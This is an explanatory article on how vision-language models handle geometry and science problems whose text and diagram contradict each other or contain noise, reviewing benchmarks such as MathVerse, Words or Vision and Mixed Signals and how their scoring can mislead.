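# Robustness of vision-language models when a problem's text and diagram disagree or contain noise

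## What the text and the diagram each contribute to a problem

Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. People give them geometry exercises, physics problems, flow charts and graphs, where a solver usually needs both a written passage and a diagram. The two can disagree if a textbook prints the wrong figure, a student mislabels a sketch, or drawing software puts a mark in the wrong corner. Either can also be noisy, with spelling mistakes or stray sentences in the text and blur in the image. Research on robustness studies whether a model's answers stay good under these conditions, though people can reasonably disagree about what a good answer is when the inputs contradict each other.

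A diagram shows triangle ABD with AB = 5, BD = 4 and a small square at D marking a right angle, and the question asks for AD. AB is the hypotenuse, so AD = √(25 − 16) = 3. If the text puts the right angle at B instead, AD is the hypotenuse, and its length is √(25 + 16) = √41, or about 6.4. Both calculations are sound, but the diagram and the text contradict each other because a triangle cannot have two right angles.

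### How a model takes in both inputs

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. In the common design, the model adds an image to this sequence by first cutting it into small square patches. A component called the vision encoder computes a vector for each patch, and a smaller component converts those vectors to the size the language model uses. The converted vectors are called vision tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarises this design for Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, where the patch vectors enter the language model's context just as word vectors do. The language model then computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

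Most models start from a separately pretrained vision encoder (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*), but Kimi K3 trains its encoder together with the language model, and a few recent models have no separate encoder. Qwen3.5 learned from mixed sequences of text, image and video tokens, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026).

All of these designs put image and text in one sequence and combine them through attention, in which each token's vector takes in information from other tokens. In the models that Brown and colleagues trained, the vision tokens come first and attend to one another, and every text token attends to everything before it, including the image. The vectors for the contradictory triangle's drawing are therefore the same whether the later text puts the right angle at D or at B, so the disagreement can only appear once the model processes the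 text. No component is dedicated to comparing the text with the image and choosing between them. If a model tends to favour one, that tendency comes from its training and design rather than from an explicit rule.

A model can lose small marks in a diagram when it encodes the image. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that Gemma 3, an open model from Google, turns an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and then averages these down to 256 vision tokens. Each token therefore represents a square 56 pixels wide. A right-angle mark 20 pixels wide would fill about an eighth of that square, yet it determines whether the answer is 3 or 6.4. The mark may still survive this compression, because the encoder lets patches exchange information before the averaging.

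Model designers take steps to preserve fine visual detail. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that merges each 2 × 2 block of visual features into one token. The model also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, so that the language model receives low-level visual information too. Brown and colleagues doubled the width and height of their images before testing, raising the number of tokens per image from 256 to 1,024, because reading print and charts requires fine detail. When they removed the encoder and gave the language model the same number of extra parameters, the model still did worse, with the largest deficit on benchmarks that involve reading print and charts. Reading labels and angle marks in a diagram also requires fine detail.

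### One problem in five versions

The table shows five versions of the triangle problem, each with a different relation between text and diagram. Where the text repeats the side lengths, either source alone is enough to solve the problem.

| Version | Text | Diagram | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "In triangle ABD, AB = 5, BD = 4 and angle ADB is a right angle. Find AD." | Labels 5 and 4, square at D | 3 |
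| Completion | "Find AD." | Labels 5 and 4, square at D | 3 |
| Contradiction | "In triangle ABD, AB = 5, BD = 4 and angle ABD is a right angle. Find AD." | Labels 5 and 4, square at D | 3 from the diagram, √41 from the text |
| Omission from both | "Find AD." | Labels 5 and 4, no square | Cannot be determined |
| Noise | "Find AD. The traingle is part of a plan for a garden with 12 rose bushes." | Labels 5 and 4, square at D, slight blur | 3 |

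In textbook problems, the text and the diagram usually complete each other. Cho, Qin and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Plane Geometry Problem Solving with Multi-modal Reasoning*, write that the diagram usually supplies spatial relationships, while the text states properties and details of relations. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning*, divide a solver's work into perception, alignment and reasoning. They sort the facts a solver must perceive into primitives, structural relations and quantities. For the triangle, the primitives are three points and the segments between them, and the quantities are 5 and 4. The right angle at D is a visual relation between parts of the diagram, and the answer depends on it.

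Mathematicians have long left part of a problem to the diagram. *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (Avigad, Dean and Mumma, 2008) gives the example of Euclid's method for bisecting a segment ab. Euclid builds an equilateral triangle abc on the segment, bisects the angle at c with a line cd, and proves that d cuts ab in half. The text doesn't say that d is the point where the bisector meets ab, so the reader gets this from the figure.

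Repeating the diagram's information in the text makes it harder to test whether a model uses the diagram. Cho and colleagues note that if the text alone is enough to solve a problem, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the diagram, and that many existing benchmarks contain such problems. But the repetition can help the model solve the problem. In *MIRROR*, Ye, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct a circle problem that depends on the equality AP = AD. The model chose the right option when the equality was written out beside the diagram, but missed the condition and chose a wrong option when only tick marks on the diagram showed it.

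An omission can affect one source or both. If only the text lacks the right angle, the diagram supplies it and the answer is still 3. If the diagram also lacks the square marking that angle, the two known sides do not determine the third, and AD could have any length between 1 and 9. The correct response is then that the problem has no single answer. ETS's *Overview of the Quantitative Reasoning Measure* explains that some questions on the GRE, an American exam for admission to graduate study, also offer such an option, the last of four choices, which is that the relationship "cannot be determined from the information given". A model that still answers 3 has used a right angle that neither source provides, perhaps because 3, 4 and 5 are the sides of the best-known right triangle.

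Noise does not change the correct answer. The rose bushes have nothing to do with AD, the misspelt "traingle" is still recognisable, and slight blur leaves the square legible. The difference between noise and omission is a matter of degree. Blur strong enough to wipe out the square removes a fact needed to find the answer, and a tester who still marks 3 as correct is asking for a guess. If the triangle is red in the text and black in the diagram, the two sources disagree, but AD is 3 either way. That mismatch counts as noise, because a contradiction here must lead to different answers.

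Models that draw are a fairly new source of faulty diagrams. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that both generate and interpret images, lists missing or misplaced labels and right-angle marks among the common faults of generated diagrams. It also warns that a strong text solver may still treat such a diagram as ground truth. In the triangle problem, a misplaced right-angle mark produces a contradiction, while a missing one is an omission.

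### What a reader may take from a diagram

Suppose the drawing of the triangle shows AD slightly longer than BD. Someone who measured it with a ruler would conclude that AD is more than 4, although the calculation gives 3. This doesn't make the problem faulty, because by a common convention a geometry diagram need not be to scale.

ETS, the organisation behind the GRE, tells candidates to assume that lines shown as straight are straight, that points on a line are in the order shown, and that objects are in the relative positions shown, but not that lengths and angles are as they appear. An older ETS guide, *Mathematical Conventions* (2009), discusses a sample figure. Candidates may conclude from the figure that one point lies between two others on a line, and that an angle marked with a small square is a right angle. They may not conclude that an unmarked angle is a right angle, or that two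 lines are parallel without any indication that they are, however they look.

These rules rest on a principle that Avigad and colleagues take from the philosopher Ken Manders. Manders called properties that survive small drawing errors co-exact. For example, a point well between two others stays between them. Equal lengths and equal angles can be lost through such errors, so he called them exact. In Euclid's proofs, the reader takes only co-exact facts from the diagram, and the text always states the exact ones. A right angle is an exact property, so the appearance of the corner at D cannot establish it, but the little square there can, because a mark or label is in effect text inside the diagram.

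A workable test for contradictions is whether the text and diagram differ in marks, labels or incidence (which point lies on which line) in a way that changes the answer. A difference in apparent length or angle is harmless. The marks conflict when the diagram has a square at D but the text puts the right angle at B. The labels would conflict if the text gave BD = 3 and the diagram labeled it 4. With the right angle at D in both, AD would be 4 according to the text and 3 according to the diagram. For incidence, suppose the problem adds a point C with DC = 2 and asks for BC, with BD = 4 and a right angle ADB in both. If the diagram shows D on side BC, then BC = 4 + 2 = 6. If the text places D on side AC, then BD is perpendicular to AC and BC = √(16 + 4), about 4.5.

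The convention has limits, and a tester has to know which rule applies. ETS treats coordinate systems, bar graphs, circle graphs and line graphs as drawn to scale, so a bar that reaches 40 contradicts a text that gives its value as 60. For the SAT, a college admission test, the to-scale rule also covers geometry. College Board's *The SAT Practice Test #10* states that its figures are drawn to scale unless otherwise indicated. Under that rule, a text that implies AD = 6.4 would conflict with any drawing in which AD is plainly the shortest side, even one with no marks.

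*HistGramBench* (Tran, He and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models redraw diagrams from old mathematics books, counts an equality only when the figure marks it, for example with ticks. It counts parallel lines and tangents without a mark if they hold within a tolerance, because it treats the printed figures as scale drawings.

Even the order of points can be read from a diagram only where the convention covers it. Avigad and colleagues describe a line through points a and b that a second line crosses at e. Points c and d lie on the second line, on opposite sides of the first, so e must lie between c and d. The drawing also shows e between a and b, but the construction allows e to be anywhere on the first line, so a Euclidean proof cannot rely on that order. An exam figure depicts one particular configuration, so the order it shows can be used. What can be inferred from a diagram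 therefore depends partly on the accompanying text.

### Three standards for a good response

The correct answer to the triangle problem is clearly 3 when the text or diagram contains noise, or when one omits information that the other supplies. When the two contradict each other, there are at least three defensible standards for judging an answer correct.

One option is to follow the diagram and answer 3. This makes sense when the picture is the record that matters and the text is commentary on it. Tran and colleagues take this approach in their redrawing task, where the target is the figure as printed, "uncorrected against the text", even if the engraver made a mistake.

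Another option is to follow the text and answer √41, which suits cases where someone made the diagram to illustrate the text. Ye and colleagues treated the text as correct when they built their data. They had a Gemini model generate a diagram for each text-only geometry problem, then discarded diagrams that did not accurately reflect the question. Neither team was testing how models handle contradictory problems, but both had to decide which source was right. Ye and colleagues chose the text and the other team chose the diagram, both for good reasons.

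Under the remaining standard, the model should report the conflict by saying that the text puts the right angle at B and the diagram puts it at D, and perhaps give the answer for each case. This is surely the most useful response for a student or an engineer who can check the original, because the problem itself doesn't show which source is wrong. It is less useful to an automated process that needs one number, and a grading program that looks only for 3 or √41 will mark it wrong.

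The choice among these standards determines which models count as robust. A model that answers 3 to every contradictory problem of this kind scores 100% if the answer key follows the diagram and zero if it follows the text. A model that ignores images would score perfectly under a text-based key if the text is complete in itself, so it would appear robust to bad diagrams even though it never uses diagrams. If models are instead rewarded for reporting conflicts, a model could pass by reporting one in every problem. A fair test of reporting therefore has to include consistent problems, such as the version with the square at D and a matching text, where the only good answer is 3.

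A user can also tell the model in advance which source to trust, with an instruction such as "if the text and the figure disagree, trust the figure". The test then measures whether the model follows the instruction, which is a different ability from noticing the conflict unprompted.

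## How much models rely on the text when text and diagram agree

To find out which source a model uses when the text and diagram give the same information, testers keep the problem and its answer fixed and change where the information appears. For example, they can delete the sentence stating that an angle is a right angle but leave the square that marks it in the diagram, write lengths on the diagram instead of in the text, or remove the diagram altogether. A model that reads both sources equally well scores the same as long as each fact remains in at least one of them. If the score falls when a fact moves from the text to the diagram, the model reads that fact less reliably from the diagram.

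### Six versions of a MathVerse problem

In *MathVerse*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 2,612 high-school problems in plane geometry, solid geometry and functions. In an earlier trial on 120 problems from existing benchmarks, most models did worse without the text that repeated the diagram than without the diagram itself.

Zhang and colleagues sort a problem's description into three parts. For example, in the problem "D lies on side BC of triangle ABC. AD is perpendicular to BC. AB = 5 and BD = 4. Find AD," the statement "D lies on side BC" is layout, which anyone can see in the figure. The perpendicular is a property, which takes a closer look to recognize. The two lengths are measurements, which can't be read from an unlabelled drawing. Annotators removed these parts in different combinations and, where necessary, added the measurements to the drawing. The table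 applies their scheme to this problem. The scores are percentages of correct final answers on a sample of 788 problems, for OpenAI's GPT-4V, Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max and ten college students.

| Version | Text | Diagram | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL-Max | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Layout, property, lengths, question | Plain figure | 54.7 | 30.7 | 71.2 |
| Text-lite | Property, lengths, question | Plain figure | 41.4 | 26.1 | 70.9 |
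| Text-only | Layout, property, lengths, question | None | 48.7 | 28.9 | 41.7 |
| Vision-intensive | Lengths, question | Plain figure | 34.9 | 24.1 | 61.4 |
| Vision-dominant | Property, question | Figure with lengths | 34.4 | 24.1 | 68.3 |
| Vision-only | None | Figure with lengths, property and question | 31.6 | 21.4 | 66.7 |

The students' scores barely fell without the sentences describing the layout, which they could see in the diagram, but fell 29.5 points without the diagram. GPT-4V's score fell more without the layout sentences (13.3 points) than without the diagram (6 points). GPT-4V still got some information from the diagram, since GPT-4, which received only text, scored 20.7% on the text-lite wording, half of GPT-4V's score with the diagram.

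Zhang and colleagues call the further loss from removing the properties from the text negligible for most models, and conclude that models perceive such properties fairly well. GPT-4V lost 6.5 points at this step, and the students lost 9.5. Part of these losses may come from how the figures are drawn. If a figure doesn't mark a property, deleting the sentence that states it removes the information from the problem entirely.

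The best-known result from *MathVerse* is that some models scored higher without the diagram, by 5.1 points for Qwen-VL-Max and 5.6 for the open model InternLM-XComposer2. This score is a composite in which GPT-4V's grading of the intermediate steps counts for 70% and the final answer for 30%. The abstract calls the gain higher accuracy, but final-answer accuracy fell without the diagram, from 30.7% to 28.9% for Qwen-VL-Max and from 22.3% to 16.5% for InternLM-XComposer2. The claim that diagrams hurt these models therefore depends on how their intermediate steps are scored. Under both measures, models relied heavily on the layout sentences.

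These scores are out of date. Wizwand's leaderboard *Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning on MathVerse Vision-only* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 85.9 in May 2026 on the version where GPT-4V had scored 31.6%, although the two averages may not cover the same problems. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, scores 38.3 on the same list. A leading model can evidently solve most of these problems from an image alone, but that doesn't show whether it would rely on the image or the text if it had both. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses five of the MathVerse versions and adds similar variants of PhyX, a set of physics problems.

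### The same content as text and as image

Deleting sentences one by one risks losing a fact by accident. *CrossMath* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by presenting each problem as text, as an image and as both together, with equivalent content. The images come in four styles, including one without borders and one with a different font and colours, so that testers can check whether the look of the image matters. The Qwen models tested did best on text alone, according to the summary in *A failure of Imagination*, so adding an image with the same content lowered their scores.

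Part of the advantage of text comes from how much reasoning a model writes out after reading the problem, rather than from how well it sees the problem. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compares responses to school word problems given as typed text and as images of that text. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 617 characters on average for the typed problems and 32 for the images, which is enough for an answer but hardly any working. Pixtral, another open model, went from 115 characters to 22. Training the models to write out their reasoning for images as well closed much of the gap between text and images.

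Results from other tests fit this account. In *TokenSwap* (2026), models that reason at length before answering lost 10.1 points on average when the input included images, while other models often lost more than 15. Making models larger helped little. The gap also appears in large models, with GPT-5 scoring 6 points lower on problems given as images in *VisTIRA* (2026).

Larger drops in accuracy are harder to interpret. In *GSM8K-V* (2025), 20 of 24 models scored above 90% on school word problems given as text, but many scored below 20% in some categories when given the same problems as pictures. Text can state a ratio that a solver would have to infer from a series of scenes. The drop therefore reflects both poor reading of the images and the extra interpretation needed to solve the problems from pictures.

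Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues (2026) found in *NoReGeo* that images often help models answer simple geometry questions. Their 2,500 items ask, for example, whether three points lie on a line or which of two triangles is larger. The text-only form gives the coordinates of the points. The image forms replace the coordinates with either labelled dots on a grid or the complete figure. The model must answer without writing any working.

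In seven of nine categories, average accuracy across more than 45 models was higher with the full figure than with text. It rose from 32.4% with text to 53.4% with the figure on basic coordinate tasks, and from 59.4% to 71.0% on circle properties. On area comparison, it fell from 55.1% with text to 50.6% with the full figure, and was only 33.6% with dots alone. In four categories, however, accuracy was higher with dots alone than with the full figure.

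The ban on writing out steps probably favours images. Checking from coordinates whether three points lie on a line takes a small calculation, while the answer is visible in a drawing. A model that could write out its steps might well do better from the text.

The comparison also changes the model along with the input, because language models without vision took the text-only items and vision-language models took the rest. Grading also counted any answer outside the required format as wrong. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0% from text on whether a triangle fits in a semicircle, a yes-or-no question on which guessing would get about half right. That looks more like a formatting failure than bad geometry. One row of the published results is surely a mistake, since Qwen2.5-7B on text and LLaVA-Mini on full figures have the same 13 scores to the decimal. *NoReGeo* therefore shows that figures help under some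 conditions, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

In *NoReGeo*, Abdullaeva and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the output of CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, without changing the encoder. The classifier answered 92.6% of the items in eight yes-or-no tasks correctly from full figures. The encoder's output therefore contained the needed information, so a model with a similar encoder may fail because its language model doesn't use that information. Unlike the vision-language models, though, the classifier was trained on 80,000 images of exactly these tasks.

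### Withholding the image

The simplest removal test keeps the text and withholds the image. *MathSight* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) did this with 661 university problems, mostly in calculus, taken from documents that had never been public. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B, a large open model, solved 40.85% with the original figure and 50.53% without it. Replacing the original figures with hand-drawn or photographed copies made little difference to accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model treats images as noisy or even misleading signals.

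Their second comparison is harder to believe. Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved 33.74% of the problems with the figures and 61.72% without them. The second score would put this small model 11 points above a relative almost eighty times its size and 16 points above GPT-5, which scored 45.39% with the figures. The language-only counterparts of the two Qwen models scored about 24% on the same texts. Wang and colleagues argue that training on images gives a model knowledge that helps even when no image is present. A difference in how the runs were prompted or graded would explain the results at least as well, and someone should repeat the runs before anyone relies heavily on them. Wang and colleagues ran only Qwen models without images and acknowledge that other families need testing.

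They also conclude that images contribute less as problems get harder. However, 603 of the 661 problems are at graduate level, which leaves few easier ones to compare.

The choice of problems matters greatly in such tests, because an image adds nothing if the text is complete. In *M2-Verify* (2026), models judge whether a claim agrees with scientific evidence that includes an image. Withholding the image lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on medical claims from 73.0% to 56.4%, and withholding the text lowered it to 50.9%. On general science claims, withholding the image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 68.1% to 52.2%. Both models clearly used the images, even though neither is especially strong.

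*Seeing Is Solving* started with 541 middle-school problems with images and kept the 376 judged to require the image. Six models, including o3 and Grok 4, then attempted these problems with and without the image. Without it, a problem lacks information needed to solve it, so the model should decline to answer. A correct answer would suggest that the model guessed or had memorised the problem, or that the problem didn't require its image.

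### Three shortcuts that can pass for diagram reading

Even when a score falls without the image, the model may not have read the diagram. Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, distinguish three shortcuts:

- **Memorised images.** The model has met the picture in training and recalls what goes with it.
- **Recalled knowledge.** The model recognises the topic and relies on facts it already has. Given a food web, it can answer that foxes eat rabbits without following an arrow.
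- **Cues in the wording.** The question or the answer options give the answer away. Chi and colleagues name this shortcut after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner.

They took 7,500 diagrams from Wikipedia, which were very probably in the models' training data, so that any shortcuts would have a good chance of appearing. For each diagram, they had another model list the visual relations and write four questions, covering the things shown, the relations between them, background knowledge and a further inference. Fifteen open models, including Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, then answered questions on 1,500 of the diagrams.

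Chi and colleagues tested whether models rely on memorised images by redrawing each diagram as a plain graph of its relations. A model that relies on remembered pictures should do worse on the unfamiliar drawing. Average accuracy on naming the things shown fell from 80.6% to 76.1%, and accuracy on the other three questions changed by less than two points. Chi and colleagues rate the models' reliance on this shortcut as slight.

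Chi and colleagues have less direct evidence that the models use recalled knowledge. The models scored lowest on naming what a diagram shows, at 80.6% against 85.7% to 87.7% on the other questions, even though naming should be the easiest task. Background facts help little with naming, so Chi and colleagues infer that recalled facts raised the other scores, an effect they rate as moderate. But naming also had the lowest score when the models received the relations as written sentences, at 89.5% against 90.1% to 92.9%, so some of the difference must come from the questions themselves.

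Chi and colleagues tested for cues in the wording by asking the naming questions without the diagram. Some models scored nearly as well as they did with it, a shortcut the researchers call significant. They had already discarded questions that could be answered without the image, so one filter of that kind is evidently not enough.

Withholding the image cannot expose all three shortcuts. Without the image, a model can still use cues in the wording, and it can still recall relevant knowledge if the question names the topic. But a model that has memorised the image needs to see it to trigger the memory, so its score falls when the image is withheld, just as it would if the model had been reading the diagram properly. Redrawing the diagram is the better check for that shortcut.

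Researchers can also vary the wording while keeping the images the same. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) uses four sets of questions about the same 540 images, ranging from rewritten versions of existing questions to new ones written from the image alone. It tests eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only six of them, all smaller open models, also answered the questions without images.

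A model may use an image and still miss the detail it needs to answer the question. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), heavy damage to images of scenes reduced accuracy only a little. When the object in question was missing from the image, models often still answered confidently that it was there, apparently because the surroundings made it likely. The corresponding error in the triangle problem would be to assume a right angle at D after someone had erased the square there.

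### Higher scores on problems with figures

Some evidence, however, suggests that figures don't hinder the strongest models. *MathNet* (Wen, Zainal et al., 2026) contains 30,676 olympiad problems from the official booklets of 47 countries. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 78.4% of the test problems and GPT-5 solved 69.3%. The strongest models scored higher on problems with figures than on text-only problems.

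This doesn't prove that the models used the figures, because the two groups contain different problems. Olympiad problems with figures tend to be geometry, while those without are often algebra, number theory or combinatorics. With that split, a model that ignored every image but solved 80% of geometry problems and 65% of the rest would still score higher on problems with figures. It's quite plausible that a model could do well on Olympiad geometry without the figures, since the text usually defines the whole configuration and the figure is there for convenience. Contests also differ in difficulty and in how often they print figures, which could affect the comparison too.

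A fair comparison would run the same *MathNet* problems without their figures to see whether the text alone is enough. A lower score would mean the figures had helped, either because the models read them or because the models remembered them. No published test of this kind appears to cover the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown how much they rely on the text when text and diagram agree.

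### Why removal tests cannot predict behaviour under contradiction

If a model still solves a problem in a removal test without the diagram, the text was enough for it. A model that fails once a fact appears only in the diagram could not reliably get that fact from the diagram. Small open models and older commercial ones have failed in this way often enough that their reliance on text is well established, though how much they rely on it varies with the task and the scoring.

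Neither finding shows which source a model follows when the text and diagram disagree. For example, three hypothetical models might attempt the triangle problem with the right angle at D in both text and diagram. The first uses only the text. The other two use both sources, but when these conflict, one follows the diagram and the other follows the text. All three answer 3 to the full problem, and still do when the diagram is removed. If the text is instead cut to "Find AD", the text-only model fails, while the other two still answer 3 from the diagram. Removing more information can't separate those two, because they differ only when the sources conflict. If the text puts the right angle at B while the diagram keeps it at D, the model that follows the diagram answers 3 and the one that follows the text answers √41.

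GPT-4V scored 48.7% on *MathVerse* without diagrams, but when it had both sources, it may have used the diagram on any number of the problems it could solve from text alone. A model can also depend heavily on diagrams for facts the text leaves out and still follow the text for any fact it states. To find out which source a model follows when both give the same fact, a tester has to make them disagree.

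## Testing models with text that contradicts the diagram

A tester builds a contradiction by keeping a solvable problem's image and question and adding a description with one false fact. In the triangle problem, a description that puts the right angle at B leads to an answer of √41 instead of the 3 that follows from the diagram.

The false fact has to change the answer. Changing the description to put D below B instead of above it would not do that. If the description makes AD parallel to BD, the problem has no answer, because two lines that meet at D can't be parallel. A careful tester therefore gives the model the false description without the diagram and checks that the model reaches the expected wrong answer. The model should also reach the right answer from the diagram alone, since a model that can't read the diagram can't compare it with the text.

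Testers write false descriptions by hand, derive them by rule, or have a model generate them. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the image, the question and the correct answer, and asked it for two descriptions with similar sentences. The first had to be enough to answer the question correctly without the image, and the second had to lead to a wrong answer. For a photo of a pizza topped with green pepper, the false description mentions broccoli florets.

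Deng and colleagues then checked the descriptions by giving them to GPT-4o without the images. On questions about everyday photographs, the model answered correctly from 90.1% of the accurate descriptions and 17.6% of the false ones. Evidently, some of the false descriptions did not change the answer, or the model guessed right despite them. The check is reported only for the photographs, so it is unclear how well the false descriptions of mathematical images worked.

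Their answer key treats the image as correct. Before each description, they warn the model that the text may contain errors, which makes the key fairer. *MMPCBench* (2026) instead builds contradictions in which text and image have equal standing and the altered question no longer has a single answer.

### Three measures and a worked count

Deng and colleagues use three measures, which in simplified notation are:

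- accuracy under corruption = C / N
- normalised accuracy = C / B
- text preference ratio = T / (T + D)

N is the number of problems, B is the number the model solves without any description, and C is the number it solves with the false description. T and D cover only the problems on which the model gives different answers from the text alone and from the diagram alone. T is how often the model repeats its text-only answer when given both, and D is how often it repeats its diagram-only answer.

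Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems from the diagram, but only 30 when the false description is added. Its accuracy under corruption is 30% and its normalised accuracy is 30/60, or 50%. Its text-only and diagram-only answers differ on 90 problems. When given both sources, it repeats the text-only answer on 45 of these, repeats the diagram-only answer on 30 and gives a third answer on 15. Its text preference ratio is 45/(45 + 30), or 60%.

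The ratio leaves out third answers, so a model that repeated the text-only answer on 3 problems, repeated the diagram-only answer on 2 and gave third answers to the other 85 would also have a ratio of 60%. Accuracy counts every wrong answer alike, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show by itself that a model followed the text. The model in the example lost 30 correct answers, and as many as 15 of those could have turned into third answers.

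### The first broad test

In March 2025, Deng and colleagues published tests of ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical images and web pages. They paired each question with an accurate text, a false text and an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The mathematical questions were 1,000 problems from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning about images. The table gives the MathVista results for six of the models, in percent.

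| Model | No added text | Accurate text | Irrelevant text | False text | Normalised accuracy, false text | Text preference ratio, false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 56.3 | 68.1 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 87.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 58.9 | 73.7 | 53.1 | 41.2 | 70.0 | 49.0 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 44.9 | 68.5 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 73.3 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.4 | 77.8 | 54.9 | 28.9 | 52.2 | 70.2 |
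| GPT-4o mini | 52.3 | 73.8 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 45.7 | 80.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.8 | 74.8 | 28.4 | 19.7 | 55.0 | 84.2 |

All ten models lost accuracy on MathVista when the added text was false. Qwen2-VL-7B and Claude Sonnet did about equally well without added text, but with false text Qwen2-VL-7B lost almost half its correct answers and Claude Sonnet only an eighth. Irrelevant passages, used as a control, lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy by half a point, compared with 26.5 points for the false descriptions, so almost all of its loss came from what the text said rather than from having more to read. Irrelevant text had a larger effect on GPT-4o mini, lowering its accuracy by 7.9 points, compared with 28.4 for false text.

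Both Claude Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-7B followed false text far more often in mathematics than on photographs or documents. Qwen2-VL-7B's text preference ratio was 29% on photographs, 37% on documents and 70% on MathVista, the mathematics task. Claude Sonnet's ratios were 10%, 3% and 29%. Deng and colleagues call the general tendency to follow false text "blind faith in text". The term describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B well, since its ratios were 84% to 88% on these three tasks, but it hardly fits Claude Sonnet, which did slightly better on photographs with the false text than with no text.

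The results on photographs also show why the ratio should be read alongside accuracy. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on them fell from 85.5% to 50.8%, although the model followed the text in only 29% of the cases that the ratio counts. At that rate, following the text can't explain the whole 35-point fall. At least some of the answers behind the fall must have matched neither single-source answer, though they may have differed only in wording, since the comparison required an exact match.

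Deng and colleagues also varied the conditions:

- **Instructions.** Adding "Please focus on the image to answer the question" raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy with false text from 50.8% to 54.8% on photographs, but only from 28.9% to 29.3% on MathVista. Fine-tuning did considerably more.
- **Model size.** In the LLaVA-NeXT family, the text preference ratio on MathVista fell from 84.2% at 7 billion parameters to 80.8% at 13 billion and 67.6% at 34 billion. Accuracy with false text rose by just two points over the same range, so the largest model followed the text less without solving many more problems.
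- **Order.** Phi-3.5 followed the text more when the text came before the image. They report this for one model only.
- **Relevance.** Passages unrelated to the image misled models more often when they resembled the question.
- **Certainty.** Models tended to follow the text when they were confident of their text-only answer and unsure of their image-only one. *Beyond Fixed Biases*, from the ICML conference in 2026, finds a similar regularity across models and benchmarks.

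### Tasks on which models follow the image

A month later, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) reported in *Mixed Signals* that models tend to favour the image over the text on some tasks. They altered the texts by hand or by rule, which gave them more control than using model-written descriptions. In the polynomial dataset, for example, they replaced one root with another number and wrote out the resulting equation, while the plot still showed the old root.

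Their bias value is the percentage of answers that follow the image minus the percentage that follow the text, so a positive value means the model follows the image more often than the text. They counted a problem only if the model had solved it when text and image agreed. The table gives the values for four of the five models in the preprint.

| Task (number of problems) | Change to the text | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.2 90B | Qwen2-VL-72B |
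|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two nodes of a graph are connected (128) | Links added or removed | +52.3 | +23.4 | −7.8 | +38.2 |
| Whether a function is convex or concave (256) | All coefficients multiplied by −1 | −65.2 | −53.5 | −53.9 | −39.8 |
| Roots of a polynomial (400) | One root replaced | +42.3 | +56.8 | −29.4 | −29.0 |
| Physics and chemistry questions (99) | A fact changed to favour another option | +19.1 | −42.4 | −46.4 | −44.4 |
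| Spatial relations in photographs (846) | A relation replaced by its opposite | +6.9 | −54.9 | −71.9 | −74.4 |

Pezeshkpour and colleagues' November 2025 version extends the range on the text side to −85.1. A summary from their company, Megagon Labs, titled *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?*, adds OpenAI's o4-mini to the list of tested models.

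Pezeshkpour and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems. Models mostly gave the text's answer for graphs with few links, but most gave only the image's answer for graphs with 32 links or more. On polynomials, the models strongly favoured the text for linear equations and shifted towards the plot as the degree rose. Stronger models also relied less on the text as function expressions grew longer. On hard science questions, however, the models made many more outright errors, which account for much of the fall in text-following.

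These measures of difficulty mostly reflect how hard the text is to use. A polynomial of degree 4 takes far more algebra than one of degree 1, but its roots are still fairly easy to read from the plot because they are marked in red. GPT-4o found the roots with 98.8% accuracy from the plot alone and 34.7% from the equation alone, so it makes sense that it went with the plot when the two disagreed. Models often seem to use whichever source makes the answer easier to get, which describes the results better than "harder problems favour images".

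GPT-4o's accuracy with each source doesn't fully explain which one it favors. It was about equally accurate with either source on convexity (94.1% from text, 92.5% from the plot) and on connectivity (92.9% and 96.0%). Yet it favored the text by 65 points on convexity and the image by 52 points on connectivity.

Another weakness of the connectivity results is that the only possible answers are yes and no. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 50.7% from either source alone and 53.9% with both, which is close to guessing, but its bias value of +38.2 suggests a clear preference for images. A model that answered "connected" to every graph would produce the same pattern. It would be right whenever the nodes were connected, and it would keep its answer when the text changed, so the scoring would count it as following the image. The roots task is less prone to this problem, since a wrong answer there rarely matches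 the other source's answer by accident.

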